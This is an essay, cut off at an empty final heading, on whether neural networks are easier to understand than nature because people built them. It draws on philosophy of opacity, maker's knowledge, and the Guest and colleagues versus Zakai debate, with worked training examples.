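# Whether AI systems are easier to understand than nature because people made them

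## What the claim says and what it means for a system to be opaque

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind most current AI systems, including the large language models that write text and code. People design them, train them, and run them on human-made hardware. Scholars disagree about whether we therefore understand them better than things nobody made, such as brains or the weather. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, write that we know the mechanism of such networks "because we designed and built them". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, start their survey of research into how networks work from the opposite position, that humans design the training procedure but still do not understand the result because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

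The disagreement is odd because both sides have much the same facts. In *Interpreting opacity*, a recorded AI3SD talk, the speaker found it puzzling that leading designers describe their systems as uninterpretable or opaque, even though we know everything that goes on inside a network, we usually know its training data, and the designers know their own design choices. To see how all of this can be true, we need to know roughly what a network is and what "opaque" means, which is the harder question.

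### Networks, weights and training

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes language models, which are neural networks, as chains of simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that represent words. The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, named for its loose likeness to brain cells. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes one number on. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In many networks, the neuron passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks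 with the same wiring but different weights are in effect different programs.

People write the rule for adjusting a neural network's weights, but they don't choose the values it produces. A training program feeds the network an example with a known right output (for a language model, the word that actually comes next in a text), measures the error in the network's own output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a single neuron with weights 0.5 and −1.0 and inputs 2 and 0.5 outputs 0.5 × 2 − 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is too low if the target is 1. If the error is the squared distance from the target, its slope is −2 for the first weight and −0.5 for the second. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its weight changes the weights to 0.7 and −0.95, which raises the output to 0.925.

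Large networks have billions of weights and learn from enormous quantities of data. The philosopher Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the general form of the network, the learning algorithm and the material it learns from, but do not typically decide the final values of the weights. To that extent, they do not decide how the system solves its problem.

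### Opaque to whom?

People often call such a system a black box, meaning that they know it, or choose to treat it, only through its inputs and outputs. Philosophers more often speak of opacity, and most of them start from a definition that Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, wrote with scientific simulations in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X, at a time t, if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

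The definition doesn't specify who X is, what the time is, or which elements are relevant. A process that is opaque to its engineers in March may no longer be opaque to them by June. Humphreys says only, in a footnote, that relevance depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof in which one reader considers a step part of the theorem's justification, while another considers it trivial enough to leave out. Similarly, philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and its output to know that the display represents something real.

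Zednik tries to define "relevant element" more precisely. An element is a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change of state along the way. It is epistemically relevant to a person who knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the final output. The explanation may be physical (a hardware register had this magnetisation), mathematical (one set of binary digits produced another) or based on reasons (the digits stood for a goal). Zednik considers all three legitimate, but not equally useful to everyone.

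The word "all" makes Humphreys's definition strict. Under it, an engine is opaque to a mechanic who understands everything about it except one relevant valve. Humphreys remarked that readers could easily construct notions of partial and full opacity themselves. Disputes about neural networks mostly require the partial notion, since everyone claims some knowledge of these networks but hardly anyone claims complete knowledge.

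Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is essentially opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He distinguished this from the division of labour in a large scientific project, where no one member knows everything but each part has someone who understands it.

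Zednik reads "impossible" here as practical impossibility, which depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can shrink the range of what is essentially opaque. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, also denies that it is a logical limit or one that binds every conceivable knower, and notes that Humphreys considered machine scientists who might follow what humans cannot. But Greif emphasizes how much information, and of what kind and complexity, a given sort of agent can process. The two readings are close, but they differ because a limit on how many numbers a person can hold in mind is probably part of that person's nature, while a shortage of money is not. Even the limit on numbers may matter less if someone finds a good summary of them.

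On any of these readings, opacity is a relation between a process and whoever is trying to understand it. Much technical writing instead treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, which Facchini and Termine call the "received view" in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*. On that view, opacity results from the systems' complexity and from their use of numbers instead of symbols that a person could read. Decision trees, lists of rules and linear models are therefore transparent, and deep networks are opaque, regardless of who examines them. Facchini and Termine object that the same system can count as transparent in one setting and opaque in another.

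Facchini and Termine's examples don't fully support their conclusion, because the users in them want to understand something outside the AI system. In the computational neuroscience of vision, they say, researchers regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could do what the visual system does. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will find a decision tree as opaque as a network, since neither helps explain the mechanism. Facchini and Termine have a separate name, link opacity, for this difficulty in using a system to understand something else. A vision scientist could be free of it, and find the network a helpful model of the brain, without knowing how the network itself recognises a face.

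Zednik gives a better example, a system that assesses loan risk. A bank teller needs to know what to enter under income and date of birth, and which output to pass to the back office. A software engineer who has to improve the system needs to identify the variables between input and output and know how to change them. An examiner wants to find out whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law. The system can be transparent to the teller, for the teller's purposes, while being opaque to the engineer, who knows far more about it. Zednik adds that developers usually have access to the weights, and that they are often the first to ask for further explanation. They have all the weights but still lack another kind of element.

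Opacity depends on who is trying to understand a system and what they want to know, but it is not a matter of taste. Whether a stone is too heavy to lift depends on the lifter as well as the stone, and some stones are too heavy for anyone. Facchini and Termine themselves list a system's size and format among the causes that limit people's access to it, and Greif holds that opacity is relative to kinds of agent as well as to individuals. The received view is right that deep networks are hard to understand for nearly everyone who wants to know how they work inside. But it wrongly leaves out the knower and the question, and comparing a network with a brain requires both.

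Opacity that comes from a company's trade secrets or an observer's lack of education has no bearing on whether AI systems are easier to understand than nature. Disclosure or study would remove it, and it could affect any artifact.

### Which elements matter: Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, sorted explanations into three levels, which Zednik applies to AI. The computational level concerns what a system does and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system does it, including how it represents information and what steps it uses to process those representations. The implementation level concerns where this happens, whether in physical parts or, for a network, in mathematical components.

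A hand-written chess program shows why the levels matter. At the computational level, it picks good moves. At the algorithmic level, it may look positions up in a memorised list, or it may work through possible continuations to a certain depth and score the resulting boards. At the implementation level, it is code running on a processor. An opponent who finds out that the program searches only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. He could not have learned this just from knowing that the program plays chess, or from a wiring diagram of the processor without a great deal of further work. If the programmers replace their code with a trained network, they no longer know the algorithm themselves, because they never specified whether the network should memorise or search, or how deep it should search.

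A complete record at the lowest level does not supply what is missing. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water: a computer that followed every molecule would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could recognise in it the properties of interest, such as turbulence or temperature. Networks present a similar difficulty. Zednik notes that many deep networks form representations of abstract features of their surroundings, and that these do not map neatly onto individual weights. For explaining behaviour, he argues, knowledge of the representations is more relevant than knowledge of the weights. The science magazine Nautilus put the same thought in popular terms, saying that we can know everything about what networks are doing and discern very little about how or why. (The "what" there is the arithmetic, which Marr would have placed at the bottom level.)

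Marr's levels show where most of the disagreement between Guest and colleagues and the survey by Barez and colleagues lies. Makers plainly know a network's purpose and the mathematics of its parts, which are the top and bottom levels, but interpretability researchers say they don't know the algorithm in between. I would not call the disagreement merely verbal, but part of it is about the word "understanding", which one side is willing to use when the top and bottom levels are known and the other is not.

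The chess player's money depends on the algorithm, and so does any forecast of what a network will do with inputs unlike those it trained on. Barez and colleagues list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the things we do not fully understand. This suggests that even the top level is less settled than it looks, since developers know what they trained the network to do but not necessarily everything it does.

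### Why this answer, and why these weights

Not knowing how a network works can also mean either of two things. Inference opacity is not knowing why a trained network gives a particular output for a particular input. If the loan system turns down an applicant, for example, we may not know which features of the application led to the refusal, or by what steps. Training opacity is not knowing why training on particular data produced the weights it did. In the loan example, we may not know what in the old loan records led training to give so much weight to a home address.

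Answering one question need not answer the other. Mechanistic interpretability, the research that reverse-engineers the algorithms inside trained networks, has worked mainly on inference. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has found many interpretable mechanisms in large models but has generally prioritized describing what networks have learned, so how and why these mechanisms form remains largely an open question. A researcher could in principle map a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation, without knowing why training produced that circuit rather than another that would have worked equally well.

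Training opacity has several sources. Facchini and Termine distinguish the training sample, the training engine (the procedures by which the system learns from data) and the learned model. The sample can be inaccessible even when nobody is hiding it. It may be too large and varied for anyone to check, or it may come from an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to reconstruct which data influenced the system. Preparing the data can also convert it, often irreversibly, into a format that people cannot read. So an engineer may know the learning algorithm completely and still be unable to say where a given behavior of the network came from.

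The same two questions apply to living things. A neuroscientist can ask how a circuit of nerve cells produces a movement, and how evolution and development produced the circuit.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that man-made systems are easier to understand than nature can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that every step of an artifact can in principle be followed. This is hard to deny for a neural network on an ordinary computer. Anyone with the weights, the code and the input can redo the arithmetic, and Zednik remarks that nothing in the hardware literally prevents anyone from looking inside. But Humphreys's definition concerns relevant elements rather than steps, and a person might follow every multiplication without finding anything to cite as an explanation. The words "in principle"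 also set aside the limits of the person doing the tracing, and essential opacity depends on those limits. A network can therefore be fully traceable in principle and still be essentially opaque to human beings.

A bolder claim is that AI systems are less opaque than natural systems such as brains. Since opacity is relative to a knower, a time and a choice of elements, the comparison has to hold these fixed. At the level of implementation, a neural network seems to have a clear advantage, because its developers can read every weight exactly and nobody can do the same for every synapse of a living human brain. Whether this advantage extends to the algorithmic level depends on whether better access has produced better explanations. The comparison also depends on which natural system is chosen, since a network may be less opaque than a brain but more opaque than a planet's orbit.

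The last version of the claim is that whatever opacity AI systems have comes from their design history. A system's design history is the record of how it got its structure, including whether a designer specified that structure, training or evolution shaped it, or many people patched it over time. No single author has put the claim in quite these words. It combines Zednik's point that developers do not set the weights with the point of Barez and colleagues that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A Quanta Magazine article illustrates the idea with a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but still cannot say how the plant works.

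If the design-history claim is right, makers know an artifact's steps when they specified each one, but not when they set up a process that found them. "Man-made" is therefore the wrong category to reason from. Trained networks should be closer to evolved organs than to clocks in how hard they are to understand. Old, much-patched software should be difficult even for the firm that owns it, and networks should become easier to follow when their builders constrain training for that purpose. A rival explanation is that systems are opaque because of their size. If engineers chose a billion weights by hand, wrote down a reason for each, and still produced a network as hard to follow as a trained one, its history could not be what made it opaque.

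## Why makers are said to know what they make

The belief that people know best what they have made is centuries older than computing. Its early defenders, who were thinking of geometry and government, argued that whoever makes a thing supplies its causes and so doesn't have to search for them.

### Supplying the causes

In *Six Lessons to the Professors of Mathematics* (1656), Hobbes divides the arts, or bodies of knowledge, into those that can be demonstrated and those that can't. An art is demonstrable when "the construction of the Subject whereof is in the power of the Artist himself", because the artist then only has to deduce the consequences of his own operation. Geometry qualifies because we draw its lines and figures ourselves. Someone who draws a circle by swinging a taut cord around a peg knows that every point on it is equally far from the peg, since the cord kept its length.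 But if they had found a round mark on the ground, they would have to measure it, and couldn't rule out a slight oval. Physicists are in this second position, since they see effects and reason back to possible causes. Hobbes holds that nothing can be demonstrated while its causes still have to be found.

Hobbes thought political philosophy was demonstrable too, because people make the commonwealth. Gauthier notes in *Hobbes on Demonstration and Construction* that Hobbes returned to the subject in *De homine*, two years after the lessons. But construction gives the maker only the premises. He still has to work out the conclusions, and he can get them wrong. Hobbes wrote the lessons during a quarrel with the Oxford mathematician John Wallis, who had exposed the errors in his attempts to square the circle. Hobbes still believed he was right, and having drawn the figures himself did not help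 him see the errors.

In 1710, the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico held that the true and the made are interchangeable. To know a thing, in his strict sense, is to know how it comes about, and its maker knows this from having put its elements together. God knows nature because God made it, and people know mathematics because they made its points and numbers by defining them. People know physical things only so far as they can produce something similar in an experiment. Vico did not think that we know our own minds in this way. Descartes could be certain that he was thinking, but he could not say what caused the thinking because he had not made his mind.

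In his later *New Science*, Vico extended the principle to laws and institutions, reasoning that people made them. This is a looser kind of making, since nobody put together the elements of Roman law, and Vico himself said that nations often turn out quite differently from what their makers intended. The strict principle only partly fits a neural network. Its developers put together the elements of the untrained network, whose weights are random numbers, but not those of the trained one. According to Quanta Magazine, developers have no idea how to choose good weights in advance.

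Floridi (2018), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, asks what kind of knowledge a maker has. His example is Alice, who knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she has just put two spoons of sugar in it. Her knowledge is contingent, since the coffee could have been unsweetened, and synthetic, since the meanings of the words don't settle whether it is sweet. It is also uninformative, since the fact is not news to her. A witness's knowledge shares these features but is a posteriori, because it comes from observing the fact. Alice's is weakly a priori, or "ab anteriori" in Floridi's term, because it comes from acting on the coffee and she doesn't need to taste it.

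This account of maker's knowledge is modest, since Alice knows the fact she brought about but not how sugar acts on the tongue. If she instead switches on a machine that adds sugar grain by grain until Bob stops grimacing, she has still made the coffee in the ordinary sense. She knows that it suits Bob, which a stranger wouldn't know, but she would have to measure the sugar to find out how much the coffee contains.

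Floridi (2011) argues in *A defence of constructionism* that people know something when they can both build it, which includes simulating or modelling it, and connect what they learn to the relations that account for it. He offered this view to complement a tradition, going back to Plato, that favours the user's knowledge over the maker's. In the *Republic*, the flute player knows which flutes play well and instructs the flute maker. An AI company can build another network by running the training again, but that alone doesn't give it an account of how the network works. An astronomer can have both a working model of a planet's orbit and an account of why the model works, without ever having made a planet. Floridi (2017) even calls the natural itself a construction, because we know natural things by making models of them. If he is right, the maker's advantage extends to natural things as well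 as artifacts.

Another argument for the maker's privilege comes from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, who holds that nobody can intend to make a thing of a certain kind without a substantially correct idea of what that kind is. *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* describes and opposes this view. On this view, corkscrews can't exist unless somebody has known what a corkscrew is, whereas quartz can exist without anyone knowing what it is. Even if Thomasson is right, makers need to know only what kind of thing they are making. The people who train a language model must know that it is a system for predicting text, but they needn't know how that particular model does it.

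### Software and its purposes

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) makes a similar case for software, arguing that people can always understand a program in two ways. Intensional understanding covers what the designers wanted, how they tried to achieve it, and why they chose that approach over others. Extensional understanding covers the inputs, the outputs and their effects in the world. The terms come from logic, where an intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership and an extensional one lists the members.

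Kroll argues that people build every system for some purpose, and that whoever deploys it has judged it fit for that purpose. That person must have had reasons, which others can ask for and check. When the people affected by a system can't understand it, he blames the power of those who control it, and he considers it a category error to call the machine itself inscrutable.

He takes one example from aviation, where engineers start with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. If moving a control must always move a surface on the plane, the engineers may fit several actuators so that the surface still moves when one fails. Anyone who knows the invariant can explain the spare actuators without taking them apart.

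Kroll's most impressive case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an arrested person is to be re-arrested. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Without looking inside the program, Kroll explains that this disparity follows from unequal arrest rates combined with a design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

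Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those a program labels high-risk and 20% of those it labels low-risk are later re-arrested. If the program labels 50 people high-risk in the first group, 20 of the 60 people who are never re-arrested will have been labelled high-risk, and so are false alarms. If it labels 20 people high-risk in the second group, there are 8 false alarms among the 72 people who are never re-arrested. The false-alarm rates are therefore 33% and 11%, even though the labels mean the same in both groups.

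This is real understanding, and it comes from a requirement the makers chose. But journalists found the disparity by studying the program's results from outside, as they might have studied the effects of a drug. People can gain this extensional understanding of rivers and mice too. Only intensional understanding gives artifacts an advantage over nature, and how much of it people can have depends on how much the designers decided.

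Kroll concedes that machine-learning systems are "as a general matter, difficult to understand at a mechanistic level". He also says that some builders simply apply learning methods to data without considering what the results should capture. He calls the resulting barrier to understanding illusory, because the builders chose it, and he calls using inadequate technology malpractice. He may well be right about the blame, but a builder who could have made a clearer system still doesn't understand the one he made. Kroll's remedy in such cases is careful experimentation or new data, which is how people study things they didn't make. His conclusion that no system is wholly inscrutable can be true even if nobody knows how a particular network reaches its answers.

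### Networks as known mechanisms

Guest and colleagues make a stronger claim about neural networks. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend mysterianism, the doctrine that people cannot understand the human mind, to an engineered system. Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, quotes and answers their main comparisons in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* (June 2026). He presents the opinions on his blog as his own.

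From the preprint's summary and these quotations, the argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People designed and built neural networks, so they know the networks' structure.
2. They also know what the networks are for, and what mathematical function they ask them to approximate.
3. Each unit does much the same mathematics as logistic regression, a statistical method that people understand. To understand one unit is to understand many.
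4. A system can be unpredictable even though experts understand it. The double pendulum is an example.
5. What people don't understand is the data compressed or stored inside a network. In this respect a network is like a database.
6. Networks are therefore within current expert understanding, and those who call them mysterious are mistaken.

In the preprint, Guest and colleagues also offer an error theory, an explanation of why so many people believe something false. They say "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted the word to sell AI through mystification.

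The charge of self-interest has some basis. Zakai agrees that "We don't understand LLMs" can be a cynical way for startup chiefs to raise their companies' valuations. Kroll describes how calling a system's effects unforeseeable also benefits the people in charge, by excusing its failures in advance. But a claim that works as marketing can still be true. Ganguli (2026) writes that "we hardly understand how it works" in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an academic essay that calls for this new science. An error theory, which explains why people hold a mistaken belief, is also needed only if the belief is mistaken, and the argument's other premises have to show that it is.

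### How many moves ahead?

Zakai accepts the first two premises but objects that they leave out the middle of Marr's three levels, the algorithm. His main example is a hand-written chess engine. Someone can know that it plays to win and that its code is in C++ without knowing how many moves ahead it searches.

Suppose two such engines both count a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5. An opponent leaves a knight where they can take it, but taking it loses a rook on the fourth move. An engine that searches three moves ahead scores the capture at +3 and takes the knight. One that searches four moves ahead scores it at 3 − 5 = −2 and doesn't. The engines have the same purpose, language and piece values, and their code may differ by only one number.

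An opponent could look for that number in the source code, or find it by setting longer and longer traps until the engine falls into one. If an engine played only from a list of memorised positions, the opponent could exploit this by playing odd moves until the game reached a position that wasn't on the list. Zakai adds that real engines don't search to a fixed depth, since they calculate further when they have more time or when their estimates are uncertain. So even the programmer, who knows the rule that sets the depth, may have to run the engine to learn how far it searched in a given position.

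The writer of a traditional engine chose the rule, so he also has maker's knowledge at the middle level. The trainer of a chess network chose no such rule, and Zakai argues that the training games don't settle which one the network follows. A network trained on the games of a player who looks two moves ahead might simply memorise those games instead of looking ahead itself. It would then match the player on the positions in those games and do far worse on others.

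Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reach the same conclusion about language. They write that "simply staring at" a model's learning objective, architecture or parameters won't reveal how it performs so well on hard tasks. Part of the trouble is that "mechanistic" has more than one meaning. Guest and colleagues use it for the structure that people designed, while for Millière and Buckner a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces a particular phenomenon. A list of a network's neurons and connections does not explain how it picks a move or completes a rhyme. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, likewise argues that nobody has yet identified the level at which an adequate description of language models must operate.

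### From one unit to many

Logistic regression predicts the probability of an outcome from a measurement x by the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s)). For example, if x is hours of study and the outcome is passing an exam, with μ = 3 and s = 1, a student who studies for three hours has a 50% chance of passing and one who studies for five has an 88% chance. The constant μ sets the value of x at which the chance is even, and s sets how sharply the chance changes around that value. Someone who knows this understands the whole formula. Guest and colleagues, in a passage that Zakai quotes, ask what is different when there are "many hundreds or thousands" of such units.

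Zakai replies that a group of units can compute things that a single unit can't. A textbook example is telling whether exactly one of two switches is on, where each switch is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). A logistic unit computes the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs yes when this is positive. To be right when both switches are off, it needs b to be zero or negative. To be right when just one is on, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then positive too, and w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large because b isn't positive. So any weights that get these three cases right make the unit wrongly output yes when both switches are on.

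Three neurons that turn negative totals into zero can output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are the switches' values (1 for on, 0 for off), one neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, another outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the last subtracts twice the second output from the first. The neurons detect "exactly one" only in combination, though anybody can work this out from the weights. Guest and colleagues are right about a network this small, and the example shows only that understanding the units is different from understanding the whole, which may take further work.

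Zakai also points out that large enough networks, run in a loop, are Turing complete, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation that any computer can. A typical language model can't loop within a single run, but it can loop across runs if its output is fed back in as input. Turing completeness alone doesn't make a system hard to understand, since laptops are Turing complete too and programmers understand many of the programs they run. The result shows that a network's general design doesn't determine its algorithm, but not that training finds sophisticated algorithms. Zakai says it is still unknown whether training really searches the whole range of possibilities.

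### The database comparison

Guest and colleagues say that what people still don't understand is in the data. In another passage that Zakai quotes, they write that databases and networks "exclusively house data". They compare a library of paper documents with a digital version searchable with a query language. In both cases, they say, the interesting thing to understand is the documents, not the paper or the query language.

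Zakai agrees about the library but points out that engineers already know the query language, which is separate from the documents and works the same way on any collection. In a network, training produces both the stored information and the means of using it. He imagines a database of chess positions and their outcomes whose developer has added a hidden feature. When a user asks about a position that isn't stored, the program searches two moves ahead for one that is, or for a checkmate. The user gets an answer either way and can't tell whether it came from the records or from the search, and developers have the same problem with a trained network.

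The word "compressed" also raises a question about algorithms, because the same material can be compressed by many different procedures. Zakai borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, in which someone wants to shrink a file of a million worked sums. The best method is probably to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which would also give correct answers to sums that were never in the file. A chess network might compress its games by counting pieces, so that two boards with the same pieces get the same score wherever the pieces stand. A network that memorised positions would have learned something different from the same data. Zakai notes that larger networks trained on the same games often play better. Saying that only the data is unknown therefore turns the question about algorithms into one about how the data was compressed, without answering it.

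### Pendulums and gases

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists know its equations, which are short, but its motion is chaotic, so a tiny difference in how it starts soon produces a very different swing. Guest and colleagues conclude that we can understand a system that we can't predict, and Zakai agrees in the case of one double pendulum. The example is a good answer to the claim that a network's surprising output proves nobody understands it.

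Zakai uses the history of statistical mechanics to challenge the idea that makers know what they make. Physicists knew how individual particles behave well before they understood some important consequences for large collections of them. Gas pressure is a simple example. A particle of mass m that moves at speed v between opposite walls of a box, a distance L apart, changes its momentum by 2mv at each bounce and returns to the same wall every 2L/v seconds. Its average force on the wall is therefore mv²/L. For N particles moving equally in all three directions, with average squared speed ⟨v²⟩, the pressure on a wall is Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where V is the volume of the box. This result follows from the laws of collision, but someone had to think of averaging to find it, and using it doesn't require tracking any individual particle.

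Physicists can explain the pendulum's motion but can't predict it. They knew the laws governing the parts of a gas before they could explain the gas as a whole. Researchers who say they don't know a network's algorithm are describing a difficulty like the one with the gas. Ganguli expects the physics of complex systems to give insight into how large networks learn.

The comparison with gases may be too optimistic, though. Averages work for a gas because its particles are interchangeable, whereas swapping two weights in a trained network can change its output. A physics of networks might explain why training succeeds in general without explaining how a particular chess network chooses its moves.

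### What the dispute leaves standing

The developers of a trained network know a great deal about it that no biologist knows about an animal. They know what they wanted the network to do, what operations it performs, what rule adjusted its weights, and the value of every weight. If they kept good records, they also know which designs they rejected and why. They can arrange to repeat a computation exactly. Kroll points out that computers are deterministic and that engineers can make even systems that use randomness reproducible.

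Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on how the word is defined. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* distinguishes grasping a correct explanation from pragmatic understanding, which is roughly the ability to do something. Developers have plenty of pragmatic understanding, since they can build and improve networks. The philosopher Henk de Regt sets a stricter test. As Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* summarises it, you can claim to understand something in science only if you can produce a theory-based explanation of it. Developers can explain in this way why a small adjustment to the weights reduces the error, but they usually can't explain the trained network's moves in this way. Zakai doesn't think the preprint's definition of understanding is wrong, but thinks scientists have other valid ones.

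The computer scientist Robin K. Hill had already defended a version of the preprint's view in Communications of the ACM in 2023. She wrote that "we know exactly how deep learning works", and that a network is a white box whose results we can't force into our familiar concepts. When a network recognises dogs, she sees no reason to expect that some part of it stands for a wet nose. People may not recognise dogs by the features they mention either. She is right to warn against assuming that an explanation in human terms must exist. The blogger segyges also doubts that there is always something there to understand, despite having "very nearly no idea" what training put inside a language model that lets it write a poem. But if Hill is right, people understand only the network's arithmetic and have no account that would explain its answers, which makes the network opaque by Zednik's definition.

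Some of the disagreement is only about the word "understand". Neither side claims that building a chess network tells its developers whether it looks ahead, or how far. But they also disagree about what networks do. Guest and colleagues write that networks "can only but provide correlations", whereas Zakai thinks they may be running algorithms of any kind, including some that no human has thought of. This is a disagreement of fact, because a network that matches positions to remembered games would lose to different opponents than one that searches three moves ahead, however anyone defines understanding.

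## How training separates making from knowing

If the builders of a chess network can't say whether it looks ahead, the simplest explanation is that none of them decided whether it should. The design-history argument, which this report pieces together from several writers, generalises this explanation.

An engineer who designs a gearbox by hand chooses each part for a reason. One gear has forty teeth because it has to turn at a quarter of the speed of the ten-tooth gear that drives it, and the engineer can write that on the drawing for someone who has never seen the machine. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network, so nobody ever had reasons to write down. According to the argument, networks are opaque because of how people made them, not because they are software or consist of numbers. A network would be as legible as the gearbox if people had picked its weights one by one, for reasons,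 and a gearbox produced by thousands of rounds of blind trial and error might be as obscure as a network.

The argument treats two effects of designing by hand as one. Hand design leaves a record of reasons, and it also restricts the structure, since engineers mostly build what they can follow, with separate parts for separate jobs. If a trained network lacked only the record, people could still work out its structure with some effort. But if nobody ever needed to follow its structure either, the network might stay hard to understand however good the records were.

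### Turing's pupil and Hayek's third category

Turing (1950) recognized that people could train a machine they did not fully understand, before anyone had trained a network of useful size. He estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years could write a program to imitate an adult mind, if none of their work had to be discarded. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a simpler "child" program and educating it. But the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, people aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

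Turing qualified his claim, and he expected teachers to understand something about their pupils. He thought the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He also compared the method to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

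He also didn't think hand-written programs were easy to follow. He said people get the clear mental picture only "with a struggle", and that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do something we can't make sense of. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He could have worked out that reply from the program's instructions, and others could have done the same if he had published them.

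The other main antecedent comes from social theory. Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". According to Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*, this remark led the economist Friedrich Hayek to his notion of spontaneous order, or order that nobody arranged. In his essay *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), Hayek called the ancient division of all phenomena into natural and artificial misleading. People produce language, for example, so it isn't natural in the way quartz is, but nobody designed its grammar.

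In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says neural networks are "not so much designed as they are grown". He is responding to a US Senate policy document that suggested opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates. Ball grants that people can measure everything inside a network exactly, but he still expects limits on how far anyone can explain one, even one much simpler than the leading models.

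Ball's category of emergent orders helps explain how people can make something without knowing how it works, but his pessimism doesn't follow from it. He counts crystals as emergent orders, and physicists can explain why table salt forms cubes, so the lack of a designer doesn't determine how hard something is to understand. Training is also more directed than the history of nations, because a network's builders choose one objective and a rule that pushes every weight towards it. Ball has a better argument in a passage he quotes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who writes that machine learning finds things that work "without the constraint of 'understandability'" that people face when they engineer something step by step. This argument concerns the structures training produces, and it would hold even if the builders kept perfect records.

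### One step of training

The formula for a training step shows exactly where the builder's choices end. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the general rule behind the earlier single-neuron example, known as gradient descent, in a form equivalent to this:

wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here wᵢ(n) is weight i after n steps, L is the loss (the error on the current example), and ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight when the others are held fixed. The learning rate ε, which was one tenth for the single neuron, sets the step size.

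That neuron had no others to interact with. A chain of two neurons is enough to show the effect of interaction. The hidden neuron multiplies the input x by a weight w, and the output neuron multiplies the result by a weight v, so the network outputs vwx. Suppose the builder wants an output of 1 for an input of 1 and chooses the loss (1 − vw)². The slope of the loss is then −2v(1 − vw) with respect to w and −2w(1 − vw) with respect to v.

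If w starts at 0.5 and v at 1, the output is 0.5 and the slopes are −1 and −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w to 0.6 and v to 1.05, and the output rises to 0.63. After more steps, the weights settle near 0.84 and 1.20, whose product is about 1.

If v starts at −1 instead, with nothing else changed, the output is −0.5 and the slope for w is +3, so w falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Because v is negative, a larger w would push the output further below zero. The weights eventually settle near −0.87 and −1.15, and their product is again about 1. Both networks now copy their input to their output, but one has two positive weights and the other has two negative ones. The signs came from the starting value of v, not from a choice by the builder, and in practice a random-number generator would have supplied that value.

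The builder of this small network chose its architecture (a hidden neuron feeding an output neuron), the loss, the training data, the learning rate and the method for picking the starting weights. The training procedure then set the final weights.

After training, Stein and Raidl explain, researchers normally test the network on examples they kept out of the training data. If it does well, they accept it, and if not, they adjust their settings and train again. Because they judge the network by what it does, they can repeat this process many times without forming any view of how it works. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges notes that people usually reverse-engineer a product because its makers won't explain it, but the makers of a network have to reverse-engineer their own product.

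### Two networks for one task

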